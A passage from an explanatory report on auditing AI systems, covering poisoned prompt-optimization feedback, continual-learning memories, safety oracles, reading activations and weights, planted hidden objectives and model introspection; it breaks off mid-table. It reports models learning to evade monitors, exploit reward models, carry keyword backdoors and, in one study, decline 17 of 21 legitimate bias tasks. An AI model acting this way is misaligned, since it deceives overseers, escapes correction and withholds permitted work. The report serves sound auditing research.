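The experiments also show why a version record should name the executor. A prompt that GEPA had optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 22.7% on Qwen3-4B, while VISTA's prompt scored 86.1%. Liu and colleagues think a stronger model can perform well despite a defect in the prompt, which hides the defect. A developer who replaces the executor should therefore treat the result as a new version and test it again, even if the prompt is unchanged.

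### When the feedback is corrupt

Every revision depends on the scores and comments the optimizer receives, which an attacker may be able to tamper with. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* using a standard collection of harmful requests. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model complied with about 7% of the requests. The researchers then told the optimizer to improve helpfulness but gave it scores that secretly rewarded harmful answers. At the worst point in 50 revisions, the model complied with 54%.

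Safety could also decline when nobody had tampered with the scores. In one run, the optimizer was given only harmful requests and a score for correctness, and compliance rose from 8% to as much as 27%. It did not rise with a helpfulness score, which apparently also favoured safe answers. The choice of score can thus affect safety even without an attacker, though few real systems would learn from harmful requests alone.

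The problem was barely visible in the numerical scores but clear in the prompts. One included an instruction to be helpful "regardless of legal, ethical, or safety considerations". An auditor who read the diff could hardly miss this, and the developer could restore the previous prompt. A preventive measure also helped against a weaker attack, in which users' messages contained text that imitated genuine feedback. Marking this text as possibly false reduced the rise in compliance from 23 percentage points to 7.

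### Agents that go on learning

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how an agent can learn on the job without changes to its weights. After each task, the agent writes short notes that it will see on every future task, and longer documentation that it can look up when needed. Some coding agents already work roughly like this.

The simplest reason to store an agent's memories as text is that a developer can read them and check whether the agent has learned something objectionable. Text is also easier to debug than a list of numbers, and a company can usually reuse it with a later model, whereas numerical memories may be useless to a different network. Developers therefore have commercial reasons, as well as safety reasons, to keep memories as text.

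Reading everything may still be impractical. In the essay's deliberately high estimate, an agent doing ten tasks a day writes about 10,000 tokens of new notes daily, or roughly 6,000 words. A company with a hundred such agents would have to review 600,000 words a day. The essay suggests training models to write useful notes, with a penalty for length, but warns that this could lead to "very dense, difficult to read memories". When a new model takes over, it might compress all the old notes at once, and the auditor would then have to review both the new model and a diff that touches nearly every line.

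Even accurate notes can change behaviour quickly. *Experience Rot* found that one to ten earlier tasks were enough to make agents stop checking their tools. A test of a fresh agent may therefore be out of date within a day.

This problem gets worse when a model's weights keep changing during deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns this way. Users who object to its refusals often have a legitimate purpose, so it gradually learns to refuse less, and the original safety test no longer reflects its behavior. The essay reports no measurements.

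Its proposals resemble good practice for version histories. Developers would log what a system learns and retest the system once it differs too much from the version that passed. A drawback of constant testing is that a system that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests. This is easier to avoid when the system stores what it learns in files, because testers can run the tests on a copy and then delete it.

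*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a similar argument for updates that are both readable and bounded. An update process is bounded if it can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. With readable updates, people can notice when an agent has revised its goals, and a filter can check what the agent kept rather than everything it saw. Neither property guarantees the other. An agent free to rewrite its own instructions could change a great deal in plain English, and a strictly limited change to the weights could still be unreadable.

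The essay acknowledges that text files have the disadvantage of being easy to copy. An agent whose learning is all stored in a few files could start new agents with the same habits or goals without stealing any weights. Agents that share a memory file can also pass on a bad idea directly. A developer can search for the offending line and delete it from every file under the company's control, but not from copies elsewhere. According to the essay, shared memories that nobody can read are still the greater danger. That seems right for agents inside a company's own systems, where someone can search the files, but it is less clear for agents that can put files on outside servers.

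### When the average stays the same

Developers who test every version need to choose what to measure, and one overall score can miss a large change. *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) studied this in a simulated hotel. The policy was a table that set prices by the time, the number of rooms left and the state of the market. The table started with the same price for every situation, and automated editors revised it to resemble an approved pricing rule. They received summaries of how the prices differed but could not see the rule or the revenue.

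The basic measure compares how often two policies charge each price:

distance = Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the shares of decisions in which the two policies choose price a, and Σ adds the differences for all prices. The distance lies between 0 (identical shares) and 2 (no prices in common). Suppose one hotel charges $100 in winter and $200 in summer, and another does the reverse. If the seasons are equally long, the distance is 0, even though the hotels never charge the same price on the same day.

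Zhu and Chang therefore also measured the distance within each simulated booking period, and in the situations that the approved rule typically reached.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Overall distance | Distance within booking periods | Distance in the approved rule's situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved rule | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting table | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
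| Search without a language model | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language model editor | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |

The search's version came closest to the approved rule's overall mix of prices but earned less than the starting table. The language model's version earned almost as much as the approved rule, so a check of revenue alone would have passed it as a faithful repair. But in the rule's typical situations, its prices were slightly further from the rule's than the starting table's were.

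Different prices are not necessarily bad, and the results come from one simulator and one main run of the language model. Still, the sales agent could easily change in the same way, making the same total number of follow-up calls but shifting them from customers with advisers to customers without them. Only a test that separates the two groups would detect this.

### Keeping safety judgements in a separate component

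A developer could let most of a system keep learning while a smaller part, under stricter control, decides which actions the system may take. Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose such a design in *The Alignment Flywheel*. A component called the Proposer suggests an action, and a Safety Oracle estimates how safe the action is and how certain that estimate is. An enforcement layer then allows the action, blocks it, asks for a revision or refers it for review.

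When reviewers confirm a failure, the developers correct the Oracle and leave the Proposer unchanged. Each batch of corrections has a signature, a version number and test results, and the developers can withdraw it if it causes problems. Correcting the Oracle is much easier than retraining the whole system to fix one narrow fault.

Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated the design in two small settings. In the first, a learned Oracle had wrongly approved 4,927 points on a three-dimensional grid. Twelve rounds of corrections removed all of these errors and kept all 783 points that the Oracle was supposed to approve. This test had no Proposer, and the result covers only points on the grid.

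The second used 15 cases from a simulated medical messaging service. At first, the system allowed six replies and referred nine for review. After two batches of corrections, it allowed nine, blocked six and referred none. The researchers present this as a check that the process works, not as evidence of medical safety. Because the cases stayed the same throughout, the result also doesn't show how the corrected Oracle would handle new ones.

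The Oracle does not have to be readable. In the first demonstration it was a learned numerical function, so the design offered versions and rollback but no text stating the strategy. The Oracle could also miss a strategy whose individual actions are each harmless. If it checks the sales agent's messages one at a time, it may find nothing wrong with a polite call offering to complete a contract. It would have to compare how the agent treats different customers to detect the unfair treatment.

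A Proposer that keeps learning may also learn to get past its monitor. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent will in effect learn to do this if it sees how the monitor scores its outputs. Developers can hide the scores, but the sales agent may still notice which of its messages never reach a customer.

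## Reading strategies stored in weights

Most deployed language models learned the bulk of what they do through changes to their weights. A developer can read every line of a model's system prompt but has no text that describes what RL taught the model. Inspecting those learned strategies requires translating them into text. The model doesn't run on the translation, so the translation can be badly wrong, as Khashabi and colleagues showed with continuous prompts.

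Some methods translate a network's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Others translate its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of activations for each token, so the activations change with every word.

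### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model began as another model, and the developer usually still has the original. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use the original to isolate what fine-tuning added:

1. Collect 10,000 samples of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
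2. Run both models on the samples and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
3. For each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the samples.
4. Turn the average difference into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that repeats words in pairs ("cat → cat"), so that the model continues with whichever words the difference most resembles.
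5. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests. This step, called steering, exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught.

An average over unrelated text can still reveal what a model was trained on. When the researchers used such an average to steer a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and doubling your return.

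Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had been trained on made-up documents containing false facts, six on bad advice that also made them misaligned more generally, six to conceal a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. An AI investigator based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the broad objective was right.

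| What the investigator had | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences more than doubled the success rate, even though the investigator without them could send ten times as many prompts. But the last column matters more to an auditor, who needs to know which false claims a model now makes, not just that it learned something about baking. If the invented heat-pump company had trained its agent's weights on sales chats alone, this method would probably have pointed to sales. The investigator would probably have missed the habit of favouring trusting customers, because it usually missed details of that kind.

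The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If all the training examples concern the same subject, a model can do slightly better on them by always favoring that subject, even in text about something else. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the relevant part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. This worsened performance on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved performance on ordinary text in two.

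Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated sample for every ten. With equal amounts of both, none of the investigators averaged a grade above 2, though mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. The broad fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left few or no traces. The method therefore works best on models trained for one narrow purpose, as experimental models usually are, and is less suited to commercial chatbots, whose training is usually broader.

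### Turning activations into text and back

Patchscope produces a handful of words. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, produces a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes its two parts as adapted copies of the model under study:

1. Run the model on some text and copy one of its activations, h.
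2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h and writes a description of it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Call its attempt ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make ĥ as close to h as possible.

Nobody has to specify what a good description looks like, because if the verbalizer leaves out something important, the reconstructor's output ĥ ends up further from h. Since nobody chooses the concepts in advance, a description can also include something the researchers weren't looking for. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions were readable and informative in tests on three of Anthropic's models, the largest being Claude Opus 4.6.

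They also contained false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training did not make these rarer. This is probably because training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. For example, if the model is reading a letter about a broken boiler, the description might call it a tenant's complaint to a landlord. If the word "landlord" brings ĥ closer to h, training will favour it even if the letter never mentions one.

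*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) measured the usefulness of the descriptions separately from their accuracy. Under the standard training method, descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do, but also contained more unsupported details and writing defects. This is partly because the reconstructor must predict a single activation. If a description fits several activations, the safest guess is their average, so training can't distinguish "the customer is lukewarm" from "the customer is either delighted or furious". Chen's alternative scores a description by the whole range of activations that fit it. In three families of models, this kept the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

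In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the descriptions on tasks closer to an auditor's work. The descriptions had to reveal knowledge that a model had not expressed, show whether a hint had misled it, and expose something it had silently made up. Results on every task improved early in training, but on some tasks they got worse with long training. A developer who trains an autoencoder until ĥ is as close to h as it will get may therefore end up with a poorer auditing tool. Bazzani and Mossing also extended the method to combine activations from several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false claims, and these extensions together improved the results.

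Even an accurate description of an activation covers only one moment in one conversation. If the sales agent pressures only customers who have nobody to check the quote, an auditor has to run a conversation with such a customer before any activation can reveal the strategy. The autoencoder might then show that the agent had represented the customer's isolation, which might not be clear from the transcript. Reading activations therefore makes behavioural tests more informative, but auditors still have to work out which situations to test.

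### Reading the raw weights

An auditor who could read a model's weights would not need to guess which conversation to run. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three colleagues published a blog post claiming that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could read the weights of small networks. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that Astra worked out from one network's weights that the network played Pong, and fixed a known bug in a small language model by changing some of its weights. The networks Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself.

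The researchers put a network's weights into a language model's prompt as a list of decimal numbers, describe how the network's layers fit together, and ask what the network was trained to do. In the strictest version, the language model has no tools and answers in a single reply.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute over three days. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each looked at four game-playing networks three times and named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

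The main clue was in the first-layer weights. Every game used a 10 × 10 board with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, so each of these weights corresponded to a known square and type of object. A weight stays close to its small starting value during training if nothing ever appears on its square. The large weights therefore map where things appeared, and anyone who plots them can easily spot the paddle's row in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

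Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than this map by training networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it wrongly concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them; the player hits them by choosing "do nothing". In another game, a falling asteroid has to dodge bullets from a spaceship below. Astra described the layout well, but it never detected that the ship was firing and called the game Frogger every time. It did better in one attempt at a shooting game, inferring that "up" and "down" must fire shots because the player never left the middle row.

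An audit depends on knowing how an agent uses its inputs, which Astra missed. The Pong agent's fault was in how it used the opponent's paddle, so a map showing that the paddle mattered would not have exposed it.

The Turing researchers then tried language models, giving Astra the weights of two models, or of two adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a finished model's behaviour), and asking which one was malicious. Astra could open files but not run code.

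| Malicious member of the pair | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a harmful behaviour that only a keyword sets off | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Guessing would be right half the time, so it would get at least 7 of 10 choices right about 17% of the time, and at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time. Astra probably detected something in the first and third tests, but the second is weak evidence and the fourth is no evidence.

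The poisoned models wrote gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour. In the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed that training had clearly changed the weights for some special tokens, which hardly ever occur in normal text, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think the changes more likely came from training on the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. For the other poisoned model, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop writing early.

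Real audits would be harder. Astra knew that one member of each pair was malicious and could compare the two, but an auditor of a new model usually has neither advantage. The work is also preliminary. Astra and Opus 5.5, two of the models tested, wrote most of the experiment code, and nobody has independently reviewed it.

Reading the weights worked far better on a network that Astra had written itself. Given the weights of Astra's Breakout player, Astra and Opus 5.5 each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. The network was already close to a program, since only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, while ordinary training uses nearly all of them.

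### Whether reading or computing does the work

Critics objected that the original post mixed experiments in which the model read raw numbers with experiments in which it analysed a network by writing and running code. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated these two abilities. They trained small networks to predict whether simulated patients with bleeding around the brain would die within a month, and planted a relationship in most of the networks. In some, risk rose once a laboratory value passed 6, and in others it rose only when two values were both high.

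Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced each network's predictions. Astra succeeded if the formula contained the planted relationship in the right direction and with at least half its true strength. It worked either from the weights alone or with a calculator, a tool that let it run numerical code on the network. One version of the calculator contained the weights, and the other returned only the network's predictions.

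| Weights in the network | No calculator | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without a calculator, Astra became unreliable when the network had a few thousand weights. In the failed attempts, it wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, and instead described how the network responded near one typical patient. That description was accurate for that patient but misleading for others. With a calculator, Astra found the relationship in all 39 runs, including runs on network sizes not shown here, and seeing the weights made no measurable difference.

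Liu and Yang also trained a network on biased records that were missing many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated the risk for this group, which made up about 4% of the patients. Astra, given a calculator, found the group in all six attempts, including three without the weights. An ordinary search program found roughly the same group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70, and its designers already knew what kind of group to look for.

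The wording of the task mattered too. With the system prompt "Answer the user's request", Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a bias, arguing that the question had no unique answer. With a paragraph telling it to make sensible choices and continue, it declined none. An auditor who gets no finding should check that the reader attempted the task.

Weights still matter in some cases. These networks had about 20 inputs, and their predictions changed smoothly, so a few thousand queries could cover most of what they did. No number of queries can cover the possible prompts to a language model, and random queries will almost never contain a backdoor's keyword. Liu and Yang also cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small radiotherapy-planning networks and named a planted flaw in 16 of 18. In that study, reading the weights worked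 better than making a limited number of queries without a calculator. Access to weights should help most when queries can't reach a behaviour, but Astra's reading of weights has so far failed in those cases.

### Networks trained to be readable

Developers could avoid some of this translation by training networks whose parts have a clear meaning from the start. OpenAI built one with far fewer connections between its neurons than usual. According to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao estimated that it was at best as capable as GPT-1, the company's 2018 model.

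Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, took a different approach with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each unit in the readable layers first computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, which serve as detectors for two features. It then combines them in one of two ways:

- "A and B" is A × B.
- "A but not B" is A × (1 − B).

In one demonstration, Oskin set A to detect "king" and B to detect "France". The combined unit responded only when the text contained both.

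A detector is easiest to read if its value is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Oskin encouraged this by adding a penalty of v(1 − v) for each detector's value v, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at either end. The average penalty works out as

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the detector's average value. A useful detector that is fully on for half of all inputs has μ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A broken detector stuck at 1 has μ = 1 and a variance of 0, so its penalty is zero too. Training took the easy option. Only 2% of the detectors in the main readable layers still gave clear responses that depended on the input, and the model got much worse at predicting text. Oskin compares this to specification gaming, which makes it a useful warning for anyone who wants to train a model to be legible by rewarding a measure of legibility.

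Two changes fixed the problem. The first added another penalty for detectors that hardly vary, and the second let each unit blend its logical operation with an ordinary one. The share of clear detectors rose to 78% in those layers and 50% in the attention layers, which move information between words. The model predicted text about as well as a conventional model of the same size. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) reports similar quality for an earlier version of the design.

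That size was 125 million weights, over 3,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and Oskin trained each version only once. Layers made entirely of logical operations are also not yet feasible, because training tended to break down late once more than about half of a layer's units were purely logical. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) leaves this problem unsolved. The blend avoids it by keeping some ordinary computation in every unit.

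An auditor can also see precisely when a unit switches on without knowing what it means, so the condition at risk here is recognition. Only 38.7% of the units in the main readable layers produced output that matched a recognizable category of words. The model spread its more abstract concepts over many units, and a learned strategy such as favouring trusting customers would probably be one of those concepts.

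The design made some individual predictions easier to explain. For example, the model predicts "than" after "The cat is much bigger". In a version that Oskin also trained to keep its units independent, about 15 components accounted for most of this prediction, compared with about 1,200 in a conventional model. Other predictions, such as "not", still depended on hundreds of components. Independent units share less computation, which may make a model worse at combining familiar ideas in new ways. Oskin did not test this.

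### How auditors do on planted behaviours

A method's results on its own test cases are weak evidence of whether an auditor with several methods would find a hidden problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on documents describing flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of scoring highly with reward models.

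Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. They used interpretability tools, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not discover the objective. The result suggests that broad access helps, but it doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference, because the fourth team also lacked the training data, which included documents about the flaws the model exploited.

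Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench*, with its 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, allows a more systematic comparison. Its models do not disclose their behaviours when asked directly. The AI investigator did best with tools that need no access to a model's internals, especially those that use another language model to write varied prompts for the model under audit. Interpretability tools sometimes helped. However, some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone did not make the investigator more successful, since it could fail to ask for the evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

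Models were also easier to audit when researchers had planted the behaviour by training them on made-up documents rather than on examples of the behaviour. Most of the 33 models in Minder and colleagues' study had learned from made-up documents, so its 91% may overstate how well activation comparison would work on other models.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones for three other reasons. Researchers usually add them in a short, narrow burst of training, which leaves the traces that activation comparison picks up. They also choose behaviours that can be stated in a sentence, because otherwise nobody could grade the auditor's answer. And the auditors know there is something to find. A natural strategy might have built up over months of training on thousands of tasks, and might only slightly bias many decisions.

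Natural strategies may also be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers may train a model to hide a planted behaviour, as they did for *AuditBench*, while a model that learned to exploit a faulty test may do so openly. Unlike a planted loyalty to some country, natural reward hacking also has a cause that auditors can look for, since a flaw in the reward suggests which exploit the model may have learned. Natural strategies that arise from a visible flaw in the reward are probably easier to find than the harder planted ones, while diffuse natural strategies are probably harder to find. No study has measured this, and doing so would require a collection of naturally misaligned models whose faults were already known.

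### What a clean audit is worth

The value of an audit depends on how common misalignment is, as well as on how often the audit is right. Suppose 1 model in 100 is misaligned, and an audit flags 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

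Of the 585 flagged models, 90 are misaligned, so a flagged model has about a 15% chance of being misaligned. Most flags are false alarms, even though the audit is usually right, because sound models far outnumber misaligned ones. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a model further, but not to scrap it. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 are misaligned, or about 0.1%, which is roughly a tenth of the rate before the audit.

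That second figure depends heavily on the 90%, and any such figure has to come from models whose faults the testers already know, which in practice means planted ones. If natural misalignment tends to be the kind that the audit misses, a clean result is worth much less:

| Misaligned models that the audit flags | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a flagged model is misaligned | Chance that a passed model is misaligned |
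|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 95 | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the audit flags misaligned models no more often than sound ones, so a model that passes is just as likely to be misaligned as it was before the audit. The audit's output wouldn't reveal this, because it would still flag about 500 models and pass about 9,500.

Developers can move their models down this table without meaning to. Suppose they retrain each of the 90 misaligned models that the audit flagged until it passes. If retraining corrects 60 of them and only hides the problem in the other 30, then 40 misaligned models are approved instead of 10. Once the sound models have been cleared too, every model has passed the audit, but the chance that an approved model is misaligned is 0.4%, four times the original figure.

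The 5% is no better established than the 90%. Every model in *AuditBench* and in Minder and colleagues' main comparison contained something planted, so the reported success rates measure misses but not false alarms. Liu and Yang did include sound networks, and Astra, using a calculator, wrongly reported a biased group in one of six attempts on an unbiased network. With so few attempts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

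A second audit helps only if it can catch misaligned models that the first one missed. Suppose two methods each flag 90% of misaligned models and their misses are unrelated. Then only 1 of the 100 misaligned models passes both, and the chance that a model with two clean results is misaligned falls to about 0.01%, though nearly 1,000 sound models get at least one flag. If both methods miss the same 10 models, the chance stays at about 0.1%. Two methods that look for traces of narrow training are likely to miss the same models, so a developer would probably gain more by pairing one of them with a search of the training data.

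## What models know about their own learned behaviour

Outsiders can seldom read a model's weights or activations, but anyone can ask a model how it behaves. The answer can reveal a hidden strategy only if the model has information about that strategy, which is the access condition. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model has this information. A chatbot that says it agrees with users too readily may be right only because many chatbots do this and its training text discusses the habit.

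### Measuring self-advantage

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has privileged access to its own state only if it can report on that state better than another model with the same outside information. Self-advantage measures this difference by comparing how well a model predicts itself with how well it predicts other models, or how well they predict it.

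Suppose the invented heat-pump company has two sales agents. It gives both the same 100 customer profiles and asks each to predict which customers it would phone the same day, and which the other agent would. The company then runs both agents and counts the correct predictions.

| Who predicts | Agent A's calls | Agent B's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 84 | 70 |
| Agent B | 84 | 70 |

Agent A is right about itself 84 times, and does 14 points better on itself than on agent B. But agent B predicts agent A's calls just as well, so those calls are simply easier to predict, perhaps because agent A phones nearly everyone. Averaging over both agents removes this effect:

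self-advantage = average score for predicting oneself − average score for predicting the other

The self-advantage here is 77 − 77 = 0. If agent B had got only 72 of agent A's calls right, and agent A only 58 of agent B's, it would be 77 − 65 = 12 points. Averaging also cancels out any difference in general skill, because each agent's predictions count equally in both averages.

### How people explain their own choices

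Psychologists have long had similar doubts about people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain their own judgements often rely on a plausible theory of what causes what, rather than on observing their own mental processes. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

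In another study, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read it said that it had increased the impact. The students who had read the shorter version served as a control much like agent B. They saw the passage afterwards and predicted nearly the same effect. Both groups were wrong, and the first group's reports contained only what an outsider could have supplied.

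A plausible theory about why someone made a choice will often be right, because the real cause is often a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Even so, a test of a language model needs the control used in the *Rabbit, Run* study.

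### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether their answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained each model on a record of its own answers. As a control, they trained a second model on the same record, then compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new prompts.

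Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while another model predicted Llama 70B's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself remained accurate. A model that had only memorized facts about its old behaviour should have failed this test.

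However, the method did not work for properties of long answers. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-prediction had no advantage, and the two accuracies were 74.5% and 76.5%. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the models also needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection.

That paper tested models without such training by asking them whether sentences were grammatical and comparing their answers with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. The test accounted for the tendency of similar models to make similar predictions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

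Two further studies from 2026 have conflicting findings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped outside models predict that behaviour. These self-explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, that had seen only the first model's inputs and outputs. Part of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning, also had the advantage.

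*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how changing a prompt would alter a model's answer. Each model learned from claims about itself and from claims about the other model. Training made each model substantially better at predicting its own answers, but the other model, when trained on claims about those answers, predicted them just as well. The improvement therefore came from the training data rather than from private information a model has about itself.

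A model may have a real self-advantage without being able to observe its own strategy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets results like Binder's as evidence that models are better at modelling themselves because the predictor and the model being predicted share the same learned concepts, not as evidence that models are explicitly aware of how those concepts produce an answer. The paper also describes a test by Laine and colleagues that is closer to what an auditor wants to know. Models had to predict which of two equally applicable decision rules they would follow, and every model did only slightly better than chance.

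### Describing a habit that the training data never named

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models could describe habits that their training data had only demonstrated. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) notes that the models described the behaviour explicitly without being trained to report on themselves. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness. For example, if the sales agent had learned from thousands of chats in which the seller presses trusting customers harder, and none of the chats commented on the practice, it would show behavioural self-awareness by saying, when asked, that it presses trusting customers harder.

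Such a model can't have copied the description from its fine-tuning data. General knowledge of AI assistants doesn't readily explain the description either, since most assistants don't have the habit.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes it harmful much more broadly. They trained GPT-4.1 models on data known to cause this and then on data known to reverse it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did. If the models had based their ratings on a fixed theory of how AI assistants behave, the ratings would have stayed the same.

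The ratings may still have been right for the wrong reason. A model that has learned to answer trivia questions wrongly might also call itself harmful because that would be the wrong answer for a harmless assistant, even though the same training has made it true. Ruling this out would require questions whose correct answer stays the same while the model's behaviour changes.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* found that very little training is enough for behavioural self-awareness. A single rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind, was sufficient, and so was adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. The vectors differed between subject areas, so the paper did not find a general faculty of self-knowledge.

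*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that models' awareness of their own learned behaviour is severely limited when the behaviour appears only after a narrow trigger. Auditors are most likely to need a self-report in this case, because ordinary tests rarely include the trigger.

### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

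Most deployed models have had much broader training than the models in these experiments. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine deployed models from six developers on nine existing evaluations, which covered behaviour such as sycophancy, reward hacking, discrimination and lying under pressure. They tested three of the models both with and without written reasoning.

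Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour under various conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures for each exam subject how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict these rates and correlated the predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means no such relation.

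| What the models saw | Whom they had to describe | Correlation |
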